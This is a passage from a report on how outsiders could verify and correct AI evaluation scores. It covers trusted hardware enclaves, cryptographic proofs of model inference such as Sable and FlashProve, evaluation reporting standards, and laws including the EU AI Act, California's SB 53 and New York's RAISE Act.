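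The pilot is weaker evidence that an outsider could verify a disputed score. Some of Google's code used proprietary components that would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI accepted a set-up it couldn't fully inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The design assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude, but here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so anyone who suspected it of misreporting a score would still have to trust it. The paper gives no score for the model, and its figure of less than 5% extra computing comes from an earlier Nvidia article, not from the pilot.

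*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public log. The enclave signs a statement that ties hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the resulting score, and publishes it in the log. After repairing a grader, the developer could log a second statement with the same model and question hashes but a new code hash, and readers would know that only the code had changed.

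Their prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. It tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on a graphics chip, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the graphics chip with the unprotected processor. The researchers also compressed the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while a less compressed version on the graphics chip scored 58.9%. An attested score for a compressed model therefore can't confirm a correction to the full model's score.

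Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models of up to 397 billion parameters with the protection on and off, using a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Well-configured systems lost 1–3% of their speed, while standard software lost 30–40%. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks on enclaves. The largest models may also need several connected machines, a setup neither group tested.

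For models that fit on one machine, legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing, and Trask and colleagues name them as the main bottleneck. Hacking tests would need more work than the plain prompts in these trials, because the whole simulated network would have to run inside the protected system.

Even in a perfect enclave, a faulty grader would produce a signed but wrong score. A new attested score also can't confirm that the developer originally tested the same checkpoint, unless the developer published a hash of the model at the time.

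### Proving a score mathematically

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the model's weights, and later proves that those weights produced a given answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, anyone can check it without learning the weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, extended this from single answers to whole test scores. The developer first converts the model into a circuit, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. It then runs the test and saves each question and answer. Next it computes a proof for each answer, which includes the hash of the weights. Finally it either bundles these proofs or combines them into one proof of the score:

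s = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ, W) = yᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, f(xᵢ, W) is the answer that a model with weights W gives to question xᵢ, and yᵢ is the correct answer. The term in brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the developer later corrects the answer key, only the yᵢ change, so the proofs of the individual answers remain valid and the developer can prove the corrected score without running the model again.

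The language models in that work were tiny, such as nanoGPT, a replica of GPT-2. Three later systems, zkLLM, Sable and FlashProve, have handled larger ones. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for Sable come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026). Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

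| System | Model | Text covered | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | One inference | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | About 3.7 minutes |

Sable and FlashProve each ran on a single graphics chip. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same text, and FlashProve needs roughly 72 to 94 times the chip time of ordinary processing. Proving a short test is still affordable. Sable costs 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, so proving 198 GPQA-Diamond answers of that length would cost about $13 and take five hours.

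Technical proofs cannot yet cover long tests. Sable's longest measured text was 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve handles at most 1,024. A model working on BrowseComp or AISI's hacking tasks can use millions of tokens, so the scores that matter most for safety are among the hardest to prove.

The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one customers use. Ordinary models compute with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary between machines, so both systems prove the computations of a version that uses whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on two Qwen3 models, this version scored within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU and within 1.7 on a mathematics test. A difference of that size could hide many of the corrections described earlier, including every BrowseComp correction that Anthropic logged.

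This also makes it hard to prove old transcripts. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary processing matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version differs from the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts. At that rate, if mismatches were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times, so Ticong's result is unsurprising. FlashProve has a looser check that tolerates some mismatches but gives a weaker guarantee. A developer who wanted provable scores would do better to run the test on the whole-number version from the start.

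Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, which outsiders with enough hardware can already run. FlashProve hides the weights but doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose their words. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its working code all match. Ticong adds that the company calls the code an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plan to use it in commercial Claude services.

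*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method that checks only part of the computation. The company running the model hashes a record of the model's internal values, then reveals the values along one path through the network. Hashing the record takes 5.8 milliseconds, and the customer's check takes about 12 milliseconds. Most of the computation goes unchecked, so the method is closer to a spot check than a proof.

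Full proofs could still help with one of the access limits described earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists outside evaluation among the uses Anthropic proposes for FlashProve, because evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one on sale. They would still have to judge whether the questions and grader were sound, and a developer could prove its best run without disclosing the others.

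### What reporting guidance asks for

Developers could adopt correction entries without new technology, but current guidance barely covers them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, comes closest to a full list of what an outsider needs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts. Its checklist for developers covers the exact model version, the number of questions and runs, the grading method, the active safeguards and the statistical uncertainty, but has no item for a score that changes after publication.

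STREAM lets a developer leave dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body. The same approach would work for a correction. The public entry could give the original and corrected scores and the general reason for the change, while the institute reads the transcripts and states whether they support it.

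Guidance from the international network of government institutes comes closer to a changelog. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators who refine a test over several rounds to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A correction entry would need much of the same information. But the advice applies while a test is being developed, when there may be no public score yet, and the document leaves most questions about tool-using agents to other guides.

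The American guidance is voluntary too. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on its draft AI 800-2, which includes a part on analysing and reporting results. In its announcement of the draft, NIST calls for transparency and reproducibility but doesn't mention corrections. In a companion report, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST asks evaluators to state their statistical assumptions, which would make a mistake like METR's extra penalty easier to spot. NIST says the report's methods can also estimate the difficulty of each question, which helps identify faulty ones. Outsiders could use these methods to look for errors if developers published results question by question.

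### Laws and promises

Some laws go further than this guidance, though legislators wrote them with safety reports in mind, not individual scores. The answers differ for the main texts:

| Text | Must the developer keep a superseded score? | Must it explain a change? | May an outsider rerun the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express duty, but it must document its test results | No express duty | Yes, the European Commission or experts it appoints |
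| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | It must keep evaluation records for ten years | Yes, when it updates its report to the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators normally test the model, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | No | Only for material changes to its safety framework | No right to do so |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | It must keep test records while the model is in use and for five more years | No | No right to do so, but the records must be detailed enough to repeat the test |

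The European Commission has the strongest power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the company's documents aren't enough to show it. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses. This could overcome many of the access limits that stop other outsiders. But the Commission doesn't have to investigate a disputed score or publish what it finds, and the Act doesn't expressly require developers to keep old checkpoints for it to test.

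The Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, has the clearest rule on explanations. A signatory must update its model report if it has reason to think its risk assessment is materially inaccurate. The update must include a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the report changed. The signatory must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. NAAIMES notes that the code requires evaluations to be reproducible. Repairing a grader would probably trigger an update if it moved a hacking score past a threshold, but a correction of half a point probably wouldn't. The full report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

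California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that knowingly left a badly wrong biology score online might break that rule, but one that corrected the score without announcing the change probably wouldn't.

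The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act came closest to requiring the records needed for a rerun. Governor Hochul then agreed amendments that moved the act towards California's approach, so the rule in the table is a better guide to what a law could require than to what developers must now do. Illinois' SB 315 instead requires annual audits from 2028. Auditors might check only that a company followed its own procedures, so the audits would help with corrected scores only if they also covered test records.

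The Associated Press reported that technology companies had signed a White House accord in September 2026 to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It therefore gives outsiders no right to see an old score, demand the reason for a correction or repeat a test.

Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could be more useful than an annual auditor because they could read transcripts and test an unreleased checkpoint while the developer still had it. They could also see failed and repeated runs, which no hash or proof would reveal. But they would need permission to publish a score that the company disputes in order to correct the public record.
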